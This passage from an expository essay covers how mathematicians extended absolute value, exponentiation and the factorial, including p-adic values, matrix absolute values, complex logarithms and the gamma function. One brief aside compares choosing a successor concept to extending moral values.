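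The proof has two cases, and the first is short. Suppose a valuation gives no whole number a size above 1. Some positive whole number must have a size below 1, since otherwise every fraction except 0 would have size 1, which the last axiom excludes. Let p be the smallest such number. It is prime, because if it were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them would also have a size below 1. Now suppose some whole number q that p does not divide also had a size below 1. For a large enough k, both pᵏ and qᵏ would have sizes below ½. They share no factor, so there are whole numbers u and v, one of them negative, with upᵏ + vqᵏ = 1. By the triangle inequality, the size of 1 would then be less than ½ + ½, but the product law makes it exactly 1. So only multiples of p have sizes below 1, and the valuation is p-adic, except that the size of p itself could be any number between 0 and 1. If some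 whole number has a size above 1, a longer argument shows that the valuation is the ordinary absolute value or a power of it, such as √|x|.

The theorem leaves open why |p|ₚ should be 1/p rather than, say, 1/2 for every prime. The usual choice is convenient because it makes the product of the ordinary absolute value of any nonzero fraction and all its p-adic absolute values equal 1. This is the *product formula*. For 12 = 2² × 3, the ordinary value is 12, the 2-adic value is 1/4, the 3-adic value is 1/3, and every other p-adic value is 1, so the product is 12 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1. If we had set |2|₂ = 1/3, the product would have been 12 × 1/9 × 1/3 = 4/9. The product formula therefore serves as a tie-breaker. Roquette reports that Emil Artin and George Whaples showed in the 1940s that it determines the whole family of valuations, up to raising them all to the same power.

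Number theorists came to accept the p-adic numbers largely because the numbers helped them solve problems. For example, the 3-adic absolute value can be used to show that x² + y² = 3 has no solution in fractions, though it has plenty of real solutions. The square of a whole number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, unless 3 divides the number. A sum of two squares is therefore divisible by 3 only if 3 divides both of the original numbers. So for fractions x and y, |x² + y²|₃ is the larger of |x|₃² and |y|₃², which is always a power of 9, such as 9, 1 or 1/9. But |3|₃ is 1/3, so x² + y² cannot equal 3.

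Helmut Hasse, another student of Hensel's, proved in his 1921 thesis that tests of this kind are sufficient for equations that set a quadratic expression equal to a fraction. If such an equation has a solution in the real numbers and in the p-adic numbers for every prime p, it also has one in fractions. A year earlier, as Hasse recalled, the Göttingen mathematician Richard Courant had called Hensel's book on p-adic numbers a "fruitless side track". Roquette infers from a 1934 letter that Courant later had a higher opinion of p-adic numbers.

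This theory uses primes because of the product law. If we count factors of 10 instead, 2 and 5 both have size 1, but their product has size 1/10, so the law weakens to |xy| ≤ |x||y|. The Czech mathematician Karel Rychlík worked with sizes of this weaker kind in 1916, and they were later called pseudo-valuations.

### Vectors

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 4). It can record a displacement, the errors in two measurements or the prices of two goods. People who calculate with vectors need to know whether an error is small and whether a sequence of approximations is approaching an answer. For this they need a *norm*, a measure of size that obeys the zero law, the triangle inequality and homogeneity.

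The product law usually doesn't apply to vectors, because lists of numbers have no standard multiplication. We could define one, but by Hurwitz's theorem it can satisfy the product law for ordinary length only in 1, 2, 4 or 8 dimensions. A theory of size for vectors with 3 or 1,000 entries therefore has to do without the law.

Without the product law, the extension is no longer forced. Three standard norms give (3, 4) three different sizes:

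- Adding the absolute values of the entries gives 7, the distance for a taxi on a grid of streets.
- Taking √(3² + 4²) gives 5, the distance in a straight line.
- Taking the largest absolute value gives 4, the time a crane needs if it can move along both axes at once, at one unit per second in each.

All three give (x, 0) the size |x|, so each is an extension in the strict sense, and nothing on the old domain distinguishes them. Infinitely many other norms also do this. For example, one gives (x, y) the size of the cube root of |x|³ + |y|³, which is about 4.5 for (3, 4).

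A surveyor has a good reason to choose 5 as the length of (3, 4). Rotating a vector should not change its length, and (3, 4) is a rotation of (5, 0). Among the norms that agree with |x| on (x, 0), only the straight-line norm is unchanged by every rotation. But this reason doesn't apply if the entries are the prices of bread and petrol, because rotating a list of prices doesn't mean anything.

For many purposes the choice of norm makes no difference. For vectors with two entries, the first norm is never more than twice the third, and the straight-line norm lies between them, so errors that shrink to 0 under one shrink to 0 under all. But the choice can matter if the number of entries can grow. A vector with n entries, each equal to 1/n, has size 1 under the first norm and only 1/n under the third. If the entries are errors, then as n increases the largest error shrinks to 0 while the total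 stays at 1, so whether the result has improved depends on which of the two you care about.

### Matrices

A matrix is a square table of numbers that transforms vectors, for instance by stretching or turning them. We can give it a norm by treating it as a long vector, but operator theorists, who study such transformations, often want more than a single number.

Multiplying by a complex number combines a turn with a stretch by its modulus. The polar decomposition splits a matrix A in the same way, as A = U|A|, where U preserves lengths, like a rotation or a reflection, and |A| is a pure stretch, which multiplies lengths in perpendicular directions by factors of 0 or more. To make this work, operator theorists define |A| as the square root of A*A, where A* is A with its rows and columns exchanged and each entry a + bi replaced by a − bi. For a single real number x, this definition gives √(x²),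 which is |x|. *Absolute Value of Unbounded Operators* (2018) gives two uses of this absolute value, the polar decomposition and the definition of singular values, which are the stretching factors of |A|.

The size of a matrix is now itself a matrix, so the triangle inequality needs a new meaning for "at most". By the usual convention, X ≤ Y for two pure stretches X and Y means that, for every vector v, the dot product of v with Xv is no greater than the dot product of v with Yv. For v = (1, 0), these dot products are the top left entries of X and Y.

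With that meaning, the triangle inequality is false. In the following example, each matrix is written row by row:

A = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and B = [[0, 0], [0, −2]].

A is already a pure stretch, by 2 along one diagonal and by 0 along the other, so |A| = A. For B, we only have to remove the minus sign. The sum of the two absolute values is

|A| + |B| = [[1, 1], [1, 3]].

The sum A + B is [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives [[2, 0], [0, 2]], so |A + B| is √2 times the identity matrix. Its top left entry is √2, but the top left entry of |A| + |B| is only 1, so |A + B| is larger than |A| + |B| in the direction (1, 0).

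The product law fails for the same pair, because |AB| is [[0, 0], [0, 2√2]] and |A||B| is [[0, 2], [0, 2]]. The zero law and homogeneity still hold.

No fixed factor on the right-hand side, as in |A + B| ≤ 10(|A| + |B|), is large enough to make the triangle inequality hold for all matrices. Bourin and Zhang (2026) show this in *Matrix Triangle Inequalities* with A = [[1, t], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, −t], [0, 0]]. For these matrices the factor has to be at least √(1 + t²), and t can be as large as we like.

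In 1976 Robert Thompson found a version of the inequality that holds. We may turn |A| and |B| separately before adding them, and for suitable turns the sum is at least |A + B|. In the example, |A| and |B| each stretch by 2 in one direction and by 0 in the other. If we turn them so that the directions they stretch are perpendicular, their sum is 2 times the identity, which is more than √2 times the identity. The original inequality failed because of how these directions were placed, which can't happen with single numbers because they have no directions.

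We can keep the ordinary triangle inequality if we measure a matrix's size with a single number, called a norm. Three common norms are the sum of the stretching factors, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest of them. For a matrix that stretches by 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, they are 7, 5 and 4. Thompson's result gives a quick proof of the inequality for the first norm, because turning a matrix does not change the sum of its stretching factors. But we can't rebuild the matrix from the number 7, as we can from |A| and U together.

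Even the definition of |A| involves a choice, since we could have used AA* instead of A*A. The two give the same answer for single numbers but can give different answers for matrices. Bourin and Zhang see "no compelling reason" to prefer one to the other, so they also study ways of averaging the two. Thompson's inequality still holds if we average A*A and AA* and then take the square root, but it can fail if we average the two absolute values directly.

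### Old laws or old verdicts

| | Complex modulus | 5-adic absolute value | The three vector norms | Matrix absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | kept | changed | kept | kept |
| Zero law | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Product law | yes | yes | no general product | no |
| Triangle inequality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Homogeneity | yes | no | yes | yes |

People choose among these successors for good reasons, which depend on what they want to do with size. Hensel's followers wanted to detect divisibility, which earlier notions of size did not show. Operator theorists would rather give up the triangle inequality than the polar decomposition.

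Values also include both laws and verdicts. A person may hold that equal suffering counts equally, which is a law, and that a particular act was cruel, which is a verdict. If that person's understanding of the world changes, should the successor to the old value keep the laws or the verdicts?

Keeping only the laws is risky. The 5-adic absolute value satisfies the product law and the triangle inequality, so checking those laws would not reveal that it ranks 50 below 1. A successor to "suffering" might likewise satisfy every principle we wrote down and still rank familiar cases in an order that horrifies us. Yet the old verdicts alone do not settle new cases, as the example of 7, 5 and 4 shows. Much also depends on what we think those verdicts had in common, as with the classifier that told wolves from foxes by their backgrounds.

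Combined with laws, a few verdicts can rule out many candidate rules. On the fractions, Kürschák's axioms and the single verdict |2| = 2 determine the ordinary absolute value. Every p-adic absolute value, and every power of one, makes 2 no larger than 1, and a power of the ordinary absolute value gives 2 the right size only if the exponent is 1. But we know this only because Ostrowski listed all the rules that obey the axioms. I know of no such list for any serious set of moral principles, so it is hard to say how many trusted verdicts would be enough, or which ones.

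Sometimes people think a change of verdict is an improvement. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong traces a fairly straight line from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, and counts it as a successful extrapolation, although it contradicted what the declaration's writers intended. In 1776 there was already a verdict on whether this equality covered women. The later view kept a law about equality but reversed that verdict, so in the terms used here it is closer to an analogue than to an extension. A rule that a successor must preserve every old verdict would have excluded it.

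Extending absolute value was easier in one respect than extending values, because mathematicians never had to choose a single successor. The product formula uses the ordinary absolute value and all the p-adic ones together. Similarly, in Armstrong's example, the descendants of the old concept of temperature include the physicist's quantity, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the feeling of hot and cold, and we can keep both. An agent deciding what to do can also use several successors to a value, but if they support different actions, it needs some way to choose between them.

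## Exponentiation: from repeated multiplication to complex and infinite powers

If n is a positive whole number, a^n (a raised to the power n) is n copies of a multiplied together, so 2^3 = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Mathematicians now also work with 2^0, 2^(−1), 2^√2 and even i^i, where there are no copies to count. They arrived at these powers by trying to keep three laws:

- **The addition law:** a^(m+n) = a^m × a^n.
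- **The repeated-power law:** (a^m)^n = a^(mn).
- **The common-power law:** (ab)^n = a^n × b^n.

For positive whole numbers m and n, we can prove all three by counting copies. For example, m copies of a followed by n more make m + n copies. The common-power law also needs ab = ba, since we have to rearrange the factors.

### Zero, negative and fractional powers

Suppose a is positive. By the addition law, a^0 × a^1 = a^(0+1) = a^1, and dividing by a gives a^0 = 1. Then a^(−n) × a^n = a^0 = 1, so a^(−n) = 1/a^n. The addition law therefore forces both values. Someone who kept counting copies might have expected 2^0 to be 0, because it contains no 2s.

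The addition law also determines 8^(2/3). Let x = 8^(1/3). Then x × x × x = 8^(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 8. The only real number whose cube is 8 is 2, so x = 2 and 8^(2/3) = 8^(1/3) × 8^(1/3) = 2 × 2 = 4.

The square of 4^(1/2) must be 4, but both 2 and −2 have that square. If we only wanted exponents that are multiples of ½, we could choose −2 and set 4^(n/2) = (−2)^n, which agrees with all the old powers of 4 and obeys the addition law. But if we also want 4^(1/4), its square has to be 4^(1/2), and no real number has the square −2. Once every fraction is allowed as an exponent, 4^(1/2) has to be 2. Including more exponents leaves fewer ways to define the powers, and the fractional powers of a positive number have only one possible value each if they must be real.

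### Irrational powers

No such argument determines 2^√2, because adding copies of √2 never gives a fraction. Suppose someone declares that 2^√2 is 5, and for all fractions r and s sets

2^(r + s√2) = 2^r × 5^s.

This rule gives the old answer whenever s = 0. It also satisfies the addition law, because adding two exponents adds their r's and their s's separately. Any other positive number could replace 5.

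The trouble with this rule is how wildly its values jump. The exponent 10√2 − 14 is about 0.14, so we would expect a power between 2^0 = 1 and 2^1 = 2, but the rule gives 5^10/2^14, or about 596. We can exclude such behaviour by requiring that a larger exponent always gives a larger power. Then 2^√2 must lie between 2^1.41, about 2.657, and 2^1.42, about 2.676. Fractions closer to √2 narrow the range further, until only one number is left, 2.6651…

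To find all the rules that obey the addition law, let f(x) be the logarithm of the value that a rule gives to 2^x. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the addition law becomes Cauchy's functional equation,

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Lototsky (2024), in *Summary of the Cauchy Functional Equation*, shows that f(x) = x × f(1) for every fraction x. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved in 1821 that this formula holds for all real x if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in x produce only small changes in f(x). Georg Hamel showed that without such a condition, the equation has other solutions on the real line.

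Hamel (1905), in *Eine Basis aller Zahlen und die unstetigen Lösungen der Funktionalgleichung*, used a collection of real numbers now called a Hamel basis. Every real number other than 0 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of finitely many members of the basis, each multiplied by a nonzero fraction. We can choose f however we like on the basis, and the equation then determines f everywhere else. The graph of every irregular solution comes arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. Boros and Daróczy (2006), in *A composite functional equation with additive solutions*, explain that Hamel's proof that a basis exists relied on Ernst Zermelo's theorem from the year before. That theorem is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Lototsky notes that no one knows an explicit construction of such a basis.

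Requiring f to be bounded on a single interval, however short, is a weak tie-breaking condition, but it excludes all the irregular solutions. Suppose f is irregular, and let g(x) = f(x) − x × f(1). Then g also satisfies Cauchy's equation, and it is 0 at every fraction but nonzero at some number t. For any whole number n, g(nt) = n × g(t), and adding a fraction to nt does not change this value. We can choose a fraction that moves nt into any given interval, so g is unbounded there, and so is f.

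The addition law therefore does not determine irrational powers, so mathematicians had to choose how to define them. The choice is uncontroversial, because almost any requirement of good behaviour leads to the same definition.

### Negative bases

When the base is negative, the repeated-power law can conflict with the natural definition of a root. Since (−2)^3 = −8, it seems natural to set (−8)^(1/3) = −2. But 1/3 = 2/6, and the law gives ((−8)^2)^(1/6) = 64^(1/6) = 2. In a textbook, Burns also tries taking the sixth root first, which fails because −8 has no real sixth root.

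Teachers have disagreed about whether to define (−8)^(1/3). An article by Ruhama Even and Dina Tirosh held that it is undefined. *The Equation* (Goel and Robillard, 1997) criticized the article's reasoning. In the same volume of the journal, *To Define Or Not To Define* (Tirosh and Even, 1997) considered the advantages and disadvantages of defining it and of leaving it undefined.

One can defend −2 by first reducing the exponent to lowest terms. If the reduced exponent p/q has an odd denominator, we set (−8)^(p/q) equal to 8^(p/q) when p is even and to −(8^(p/q)) when p is odd. The addition law holds for all these exponents, but the repeated-power law can fail, as the calculation with 64 shows. It fails even for square roots, since ((−8)^2)^(1/2) is 8, not −8.

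The rule also prevents us from extending powers to irrational exponents as before. It gives (−8)^(2/3) = 4, but for 667/999, which is about a thousandth larger than 2/3, it gives about −4.01. Powers with exponents near √2 also differ in sign, so they don't approach a single value there. We can treat negative bases in two ways, because different purposes require different laws. We have good reason to accept −2 as the value of (−8)^(1/3) if we want to solve x^3 = −8, but good reason to exclude negative bases if we want a power for every real exponent.

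### The logarithms of negative numbers

The natural logarithm of x, written log x here, is the exponent to which we must raise e (about 2.718) to get x. The addition law for powers gives log(ab) = log a + log b, so log(a²) = 2 log a. No real power of e is negative, so log(−1) is not a real number unless we change one of these rules.

*Leibniz, Bernoulli and the Logarithms of Negative Numbers*, by Bal, describes twelve letters from March 1712 to July 1713 in which Gottfried Leibniz and Johann Bernoulli argued about whether negative numbers have logarithms. Both men defined logarithms by matching a sequence with equal steps, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, to a sequence with equal ratios, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Each term in the first sequence was the logarithm of the matching term in the second. Neither man defined logarithms by exponents. Leibniz argued that −1 has no logarithm, because half of that logarithm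 would have to be the logarithm of √−1, which he thought absurd. Bernoulli argued that log(−x) = log x, because both have the same derivative, and therefore log(−1) = log 1 = 0.

Leibniz objected that 1, −1 and √−1 would then all have the same logarithm. Bernoulli avoided this by denying that half the logarithm of a negative number is the logarithm of its square root. He held that negative numbers form their own sequence, starting from −1 instead of 1. Bal reads Leibniz as wanting above all to keep the laws of logarithms, and Bernoulli as willing to give them up to extend logarithms to negative numbers.

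In *On the Controversy Between Messrs. Leibniz and Bernoulli Concerning Logarithms*, written in 1749, Bernoulli's former student Leonhard Euler concluded that both positions led to contradictions. He pointed out that log 2x also has the same derivative as log x, though nobody thinks the two are equal. A stronger argument for Bernoulli's position was that (−1)² = 1² seems to give 2 log(−1) = 2 log 1 = 0. But the same argument with (√−1)^4 = 1 gives log √−1 = 0, which contradicts a formula Bernoulli had found in 1702. Leibniz's position also seemed to lead to a contradiction. If log(−1) were some number ω other than 0, then 2ω would be the logarithm of (−1)² = 1, which is 0, so ω would have to be 0 after all.

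This last objection may not have troubled Leibniz. Bal notes that when Leibniz called log(−1) imaginary, he meant that it did not exist, while Euler took him to mean that it was a multiple of √−1. One can consistently leave log(−1) undefined, as many school textbooks do.

Euler traced the contradictions to an assumption that mathematicians made "almost without noticing it", that each number has only one logarithm. In fact, each has infinitely many. To see this, we need Euler's formula

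e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ,

where i is √−1 and θ is an angle measured so that a full turn is 2π. The right-hand side is the complex number at distance 1 from 0 in the direction θ. A half turn gives e^(πi) = −1, and any number of extra full turns leads back to the same place. The logarithms are therefore:

- **for 1:** 0, ±2πi, ±4πi, …
- **for −1:** ±πi, ±3πi, ±5πi, …
- **for i:** πi/2, 5πi/2, −3πi/2, …

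Doubling any logarithm of −1 gives a logarithm of 1, but never 0, so Bernoulli's best argument no longer shows that log(−1) is 0. The law log(ab) = log a + log b still holds if we take it to mean that the logarithms of ab are exactly the sums of a logarithm of a and a logarithm of b. But doubling the logarithms of a number misses some logarithms of its square. Doubling the logarithms of 1, for example, gives 0, ±4πi, ±8πi and so on, but not ±2πi. Euler noticed this, and suggested that "twice the logarithm" should mean the sum of any two logarithms of the number, whether or not they are the same.

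According to Bal, many mathematicians remained unconvinced, partly because Euler's proof used an infinitely small number that he never clearly defined. Bradley reports in *The Nodding Sphere and the Bird's Beak* that one opponent, Jean le Rond d'Alembert, agreed with Bernoulli that log(−x) = log x and debated the matter with Euler at length.

Leibniz and Bernoulli had been arguing about which of the known laws to give up, and Euler gave up one that neither of them had listed. The same thing happened later with octonions and the associative law.

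Mathematicians still use two extensions of the logarithm, because they sometimes need a single answer. In those cases, they conventionally use the *principal value*, the logarithm whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. This is an extension in the strict sense, since every positive number keeps its old logarithm. But the addition law, log(ab) = log a + log b, no longer always holds. The principal value of log(−1) is πi, and πi + πi = 2πi, while the principal value of log((−1)(−1)) = log 1 is 0. Euler's version keeps the addition law, but it gives the number 1 infinitely many logarithms where it used to have one.

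### Complex powers

The addition law does not imply Euler's formula. We could define e^(x+iy) as e^x and ignore y. This definition agrees with the real powers of e, obeys the addition law and is continuous, so requiring continuity, which settled the irrational powers, doesn't exclude it.

The usual tie-breaking condition is that the function must have a complex derivative, meaning the same rate of change in every direction. For a small real number h, e^h is close to 1 + h, so e^(ih) must be close to 1 + ih. If θ is divided into n equal parts, the addition law implies that e^(iθ) is close to (1 + iθ/n)^n when n is large. Each factor turns the plane by about θ/n and hardly changes lengths, so together they turn it by θ, which gives Euler's formula.

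For any other base, mathematicians define a^b as e^(b log a), which has as many values as the logarithm provides. To compute i^i, we multiply each logarithm of i by i:

- πi/2 gives e^(−π/2), about 0.208.
- 5πi/2 gives e^(−5π/2), about 0.0004.
- −3πi/2 gives e^(3π/2), about 111.3.

The expression i^i has infinitely many values, all of them real. Its principal value is about 0.208, but only the convention for choosing a logarithm favours this over another value, such as 111.3. Nothing in the old use of powers does. Whole-number powers still have a single value under this definition, because multiplying full turns by a whole number gives full turns again. But 4^(1/2) has the values 2 and −2, so the argument that excluded −2 no longer works once powers can be complex.

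In 1827 the Danish mathematician Thomas Clausen published a puzzle about complex powers as an exercise in Crelle's journal. Aslaksen, in *Multiple-valued complex functions and computer algebra*, works through it. The simplest case goes as follows:

1. A full turn changes nothing, so e^(1+2πi) = e.
2. Raise both sides to the power 1 + 2πi. The right-hand side becomes e^(1+2πi), which is e again.
3. By the repeated-power law, the left-hand side becomes e^((1+2πi)²) = e^(1 + 4πi − 4π²).
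4. The term 4πi is two full turns, so this equals e × e^(−4π²).
5. Hence e = e × e^(−4π²), which means that e^(−4π²) = 1.

But e^(−4π²) is about 0.000000000000000007. The mistake is in step 3, because (a^b)^c = a^(bc) does not hold for complex powers in general. To raise e^(1+2πi) to a power, we must first take its logarithm. This number equals e, and the principal value of log e is 1, not 1 + 2πi. Step 3 is wrong because it keeps the 2πi in the exponent.

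Aslaksen gives a corrected law, (e^z)^w = e^(zw) × e^(−2πikw), where k is the number of full turns that taking the principal value removes from z. In Clausen's example k is 1, and the extra factor is e^(4π²), which the calculation was missing. The common-power law also fails for principal values: (−1)^(1/2) × (−1)^(1/2) = i × i = −1, but ((−1) × (−1))^(1/2) = 1. The addition law still holds, because both sides use the same logarithm of the same base.

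These failures matter for computer algebra programs, which simplify formulas automatically. Aslaksen lists tests for such programs. For example, a program should simplify log(zw) − log z − log w to 0 if z and w are positive, but should leave it unchanged if they may be complex. A programmer who tried the simplification only on positive numbers would never see it fail.

### Matrices

For a real or complex number x, e^x is the sum of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … The same series makes sense for a square matrix M, with the identity matrix I in place of 1, and mathematicians call its sum exp(M). Take the matrices

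A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

Both A² and B² are 0, so their series stop after two terms. This gives exp(A) = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and exp(B) = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and therefore

exp(A)exp(B) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The matrix A + B is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], and its square is I. The even terms of its series add up to I multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/24 + …, which is cosh 1, about 1.543. The odd terms add up to A + B multiplied by 1 + 1/6 + 1/120 + …, which is sinh 1, about 1.175. So

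exp(A + B) = [[cosh 1, sinh 1], [sinh 1, cosh 1]] ≈ [[1.543, 1.175], [1.175, 1.543]].

The addition law fails here because A + B = B + A, so the law would require exp(A)exp(B) and exp(B)exp(A) to be equal, but the product in the opposite order is [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The law does hold whenever AB = BA, so it still holds for multiples of a single matrix.

We could have kept the addition law for all matrices by defining exp differently. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, let t be the sum of the top left and bottom right entries, and define exp(M) as e^(t/2) × I. This agrees with ordinary powers of e, since it gives e^x × I when M is x × I. It also obeys the addition law, because adding matrices adds their values of t. But it gives I for A, for B and for the zero matrix, because it discards nearly everything that distinguishes one matrix from another.

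Mathematicians chose the series because it describes change over time. If a vector v changes at the rate Mv, it becomes exp(M)v after one unit of time. The product exp(A)exp(B) describes one unit of change under B followed by one unit under A, and exp(A + B) describes both changes happening together. Starting from (1, 0), the separate changes lead to (2, 1) and the simultaneous ones to about (1.54, 1.18), so a definition that made exp(A)exp(B) equal exp(A + B) would describe these changes incorrectly.

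### Infinite powers

We can understand 2^3 in at least two ways. One is to start from 1 and double three times. Another is to count the ways of making three choices with two options each, for example by listing the eight strings 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. Both give 8, so in ordinary arithmetic nobody needs to separate doubling from counting choices.

Mathematicians define powers of 2 for ordinals by repeated doubling. Ordinals number the positions in an ordered sequence, including positions that come after infinitely many others. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes directly after all the finite ones, 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Doubling from 1 gives 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and 2^ω is the first ordinal after all of these, which is ω itself. Only the finite ordinals come before ω, and we can list them one after another, so 2^ω is countable.

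Cardinals measure how many members a collection has, and we define their powers by counting choices. For example, 2 raised to the number of counting numbers is the number of ways to form an infinite string by choosing 0 or 1 for each digit. Georg Cantor, who compared infinite collections by pairing off their members, proved that no list contains all these strings. Given any list, we can write a string that differs from the first string in its first digit, from the second string in its second digit, and so on. This string is not on the list, so the power is uncountable.

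The difference also appears in the strings. The ordinal power corresponds to the infinite strings with only finitely many 1s, each of which is one counting number written backwards in binary. Finite strings always have finitely many 1s, so the restriction excludes none of them.

The cardinal and ordinal powers both agree with the ordinary power on finite numbers, and both obey the addition and repeated-power laws. The common-power law holds for cardinals but not for ordinals, since (2 × 2)^ω is ω, while 2^ω × 2^ω is ω × ω, a larger ordinal. This could be a reason to prefer the cardinal power, but the cardinal power would not help someone who wanted to number the steps of a process. Mathematicians kept both, so a writer has to make clear which one 2^ω means.

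### Zero to the power of zero

The addition law gives 0^0 × 0^0 = 0^(0+0) = 0^0, so 0^0 must be 0 or 1. Each value fits a familiar pattern, since 0 raised to any positive power is 0, and every positive number raised to the power 0 is 1.

Cauchy's *Cours d'analyse* (1821) listed 0^0 among expressions with indeterminate values. If a positive x and a y of either sign both approach 0, x^y may approach any limit from 0 to infinity, depending on how x and y approach 0. In the 1830s the Italian count Guglielmo Libri nevertheless used 0^0 = 1. With that value, 0^(0^x) is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so he could use it to switch a term in a formula on or off. August Möbius defended Libri with a supposed proof that x^y always approaches 1. A critic who signed himself "S" replied with a counterexample. As x approaches 0 through positive values, so does e^(−1/x), but (e^(−1/x))^x is always e^(−1),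 about 0.37.

Knuth, in *Two Notes on Notation*, published in 1992, reports that the debate apparently ended with the conclusion that 0^0 should be undefined, and answers, "But no, no, ten thousand times no!" One of Knuth's arguments uses the binomial theorem, which for the power 2 is

(x + y)^2 = x^0 y^2 + 2x^1 y^1 + x^2 y^0.

If x = 0 and y = 1, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0^0, so the theorem holds only if 0^0 is 1. The other argument is that 0^0 counts the ways to make no choices when no options are available, and there is exactly one way to do nothing.

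Knuth holds that 0^0 has the value 1, but he agrees with Cauchy that knowing x and y both approach 0 is not enough to find the limit of x^y. The arguments for 1 are strong because whole-number exponents occur throughout algebra and combinatorics, and leaving 0^0 undefined would add an exception to many formulas. Continuity settled the value of 2^√2, but it cannot settle 0^0. Close to the point where x and y are both 0, x^y takes values near 0 and values near 1, so the function is discontinuous there whatever value we give to 0^0.

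## The factorial between whole numbers: choosing one extension among infinitely many

The factorial of a positive whole number n, written n!, is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. The first six factorials are 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720. To get from one to the next, we multiply by the next whole number, so 6! = 6 × 5!.

At first (5½)! has no meaning, just as 2^√2 had none. Requiring smoothness excluded the irregular solutions of Cauchy's equation, but it does not determine a single extension of the factorial. Other functions are just as smooth as the one mathematicians adopted in the eighteenth century, and they also obey the rule x! = x · (x − 1)!.

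### Euler's answer

The corresponding problem for sums is easy. The sum 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2, and putting n = 5½ into this formula gives 17⅞. But no formula built from ordinary algebra gives the factorials, as Philip Davis explains in *Leonhard Euler's Integral* (1959).

The problem of finding values between the factorials goes back at least to a book of 1655 by John Wallis, who, according to Ranjan Roy, solved it for halves. In the 1720s Christian Goldbach, a German scholar in Russia, asked several mathematicians about it. Gronau (2003), in *Why is the gamma function so as it is?*, describes the letters he received. Daniel Bernoulli answered first, on 6 October 1729, with an infinite product. Bernoulli tested the formula on 3! using only the first part of the product, and got 6 1/204 instead of 6. Leonhard Euler, who was 22, wrote a week later with a different product that has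 the same limit:

x! = the limit, as N grows, of N! × (N + 1)^x / ((x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + N)).

Gronau finds Euler's reasoning in a later paper. Suppose N is very large and x is a small whole number. To get from N! to (N + x)!, we multiply by N + 1, N + 2 and so on up to N + x. These factors are nearly equal, so (N + x)! is close to N! × (N + 1)^x. This expression also makes sense when x is a fraction, and Euler assumed that the approximation still held. Dividing (N + x)! by N + x, N + x − 1 and so on down to x + 1 gives x!.

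For x = ½, Euler recognised a product that Wallis had used to calculate π, and found that (½)! = √π/2, or about 0.8862. Multiplying by 1½, 2½, 3½, 4½ and 5½ then gives (5½)! ≈ 287.885.

Davis suggests that π led Euler to the next step, since π is connected with the area of a circle and mathematicians calculate areas with integrals. Euler started from an integral that he could work out for whole numbers n. In modern notation, and for a small positive number g, his calculation gives

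n! / ((1 + g)(1 + 2g)…(1 + ng)) = (1 + (n + 1)g)/(1 + g) × ∫₀¹ ((1 − y^(g/(1+g)))/g)ⁿ dy.

As g shrinks to 0, the left-hand side approaches n!, the fraction in front of the integral approaches 1, and the expression inside the outer brackets approaches −log y. So

n! = ∫₀¹ (−log y)ⁿ dy.

Euler sent Goldbach this formula in January 1730. Since −log y is positive when y is between 0 and 1, we can raise it to a fractional power, and the formula gives a value for (½)! as well as for 3!.

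Mathematicians now usually write the integral as

Γ(x) = ∫₀^∞ t^(x−1) e^(−t) dt, for x > 0,

and call Γ the *gamma function*. For historical reasons the argument is one larger than in the factorial, so Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. Thus Γ(½) = √π, and Γ(1½) is the value √π/2 that Euler found for (½)!.

The rule for getting from one factorial to the next becomes the *recurrence*

f(x + 1) = x f(x).

We can show that Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x) by integrating the derivative of t^x e^(−t) from 0 to infinity. The derivative is x t^(x−1) e^(−t) − t^x e^(−t), so its integral is xΓ(x) − Γ(x + 1). This integral is 0 because t^x e^(−t) is 0 at t = 0 and approaches 0 as t grows.

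### Smooth rivals

Euler knew that a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values elsewhere. In a paper written in 1749, he took the simple case f(n) = n. The function f(x) = x has these values, but so does x plus any multiple of sin 2πx, which is 0 at every whole number.

This may have troubled mathematicians less in 1729 than it would now. Davis explains that they more or less equated functions with formulas, so an arbitrary curve through the points would not have counted as an answer. *Some aspects of Euler's theory of series* (1999) likewise describes Euler in the 1730s as looking for natural, explicit functions. But he had no precise test for which formulas were natural.

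The recurrence rules out some candidates but still leaves infinitely many. We can choose any values between 1 and 2, as long as f(1) = f(2) = 1, and the recurrence then determines all the others. For example, Davis sets f(x) = 1 throughout this interval, which gives (5½)! the value 5½ × 4½ × 3½ × 2½ × 1½, or about 324.84.

The graph of this function has corners at the whole numbers, so we might exclude it by requiring smoothness. But consider

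R(x) = Γ(x)(1 + 0.5 sin 2πx).

The factor in brackets is 1 at every whole number, so R has all the factorial values. The factor also repeats with period 1, so R(x + 1) = xR(x). It always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so R(x) is positive whenever x is. Like Γ, R has derivatives of every order. Yet at x = 1.25, where the sine is 1, R is about 1.36 and Γ is about 0.91. Any other number between −1 and 1 could replace 0.5, so there are infinitely many such functions.

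We could also require the graph to be *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes below it. Γ is convex for x > 0, but R is not, because its ripple is too large. If we replace 0.5 with 0.01, we get Γ(x)(1 + 0.01 sin 2πx), which is convex too. This function is smooth and positive, obeys the recurrence and increases from x = 2 onwards.

### The Bohr–Mollerup theorem

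In 1922 the Danish mathematicians Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup published a condition that does exclude all the rivals. A positive function f is *logarithmically convex* if the graph of log f is convex. In symbols, for all positive x and y and every t between 0 and 1,

log f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t log f(x) + (1 − t) log f(y).

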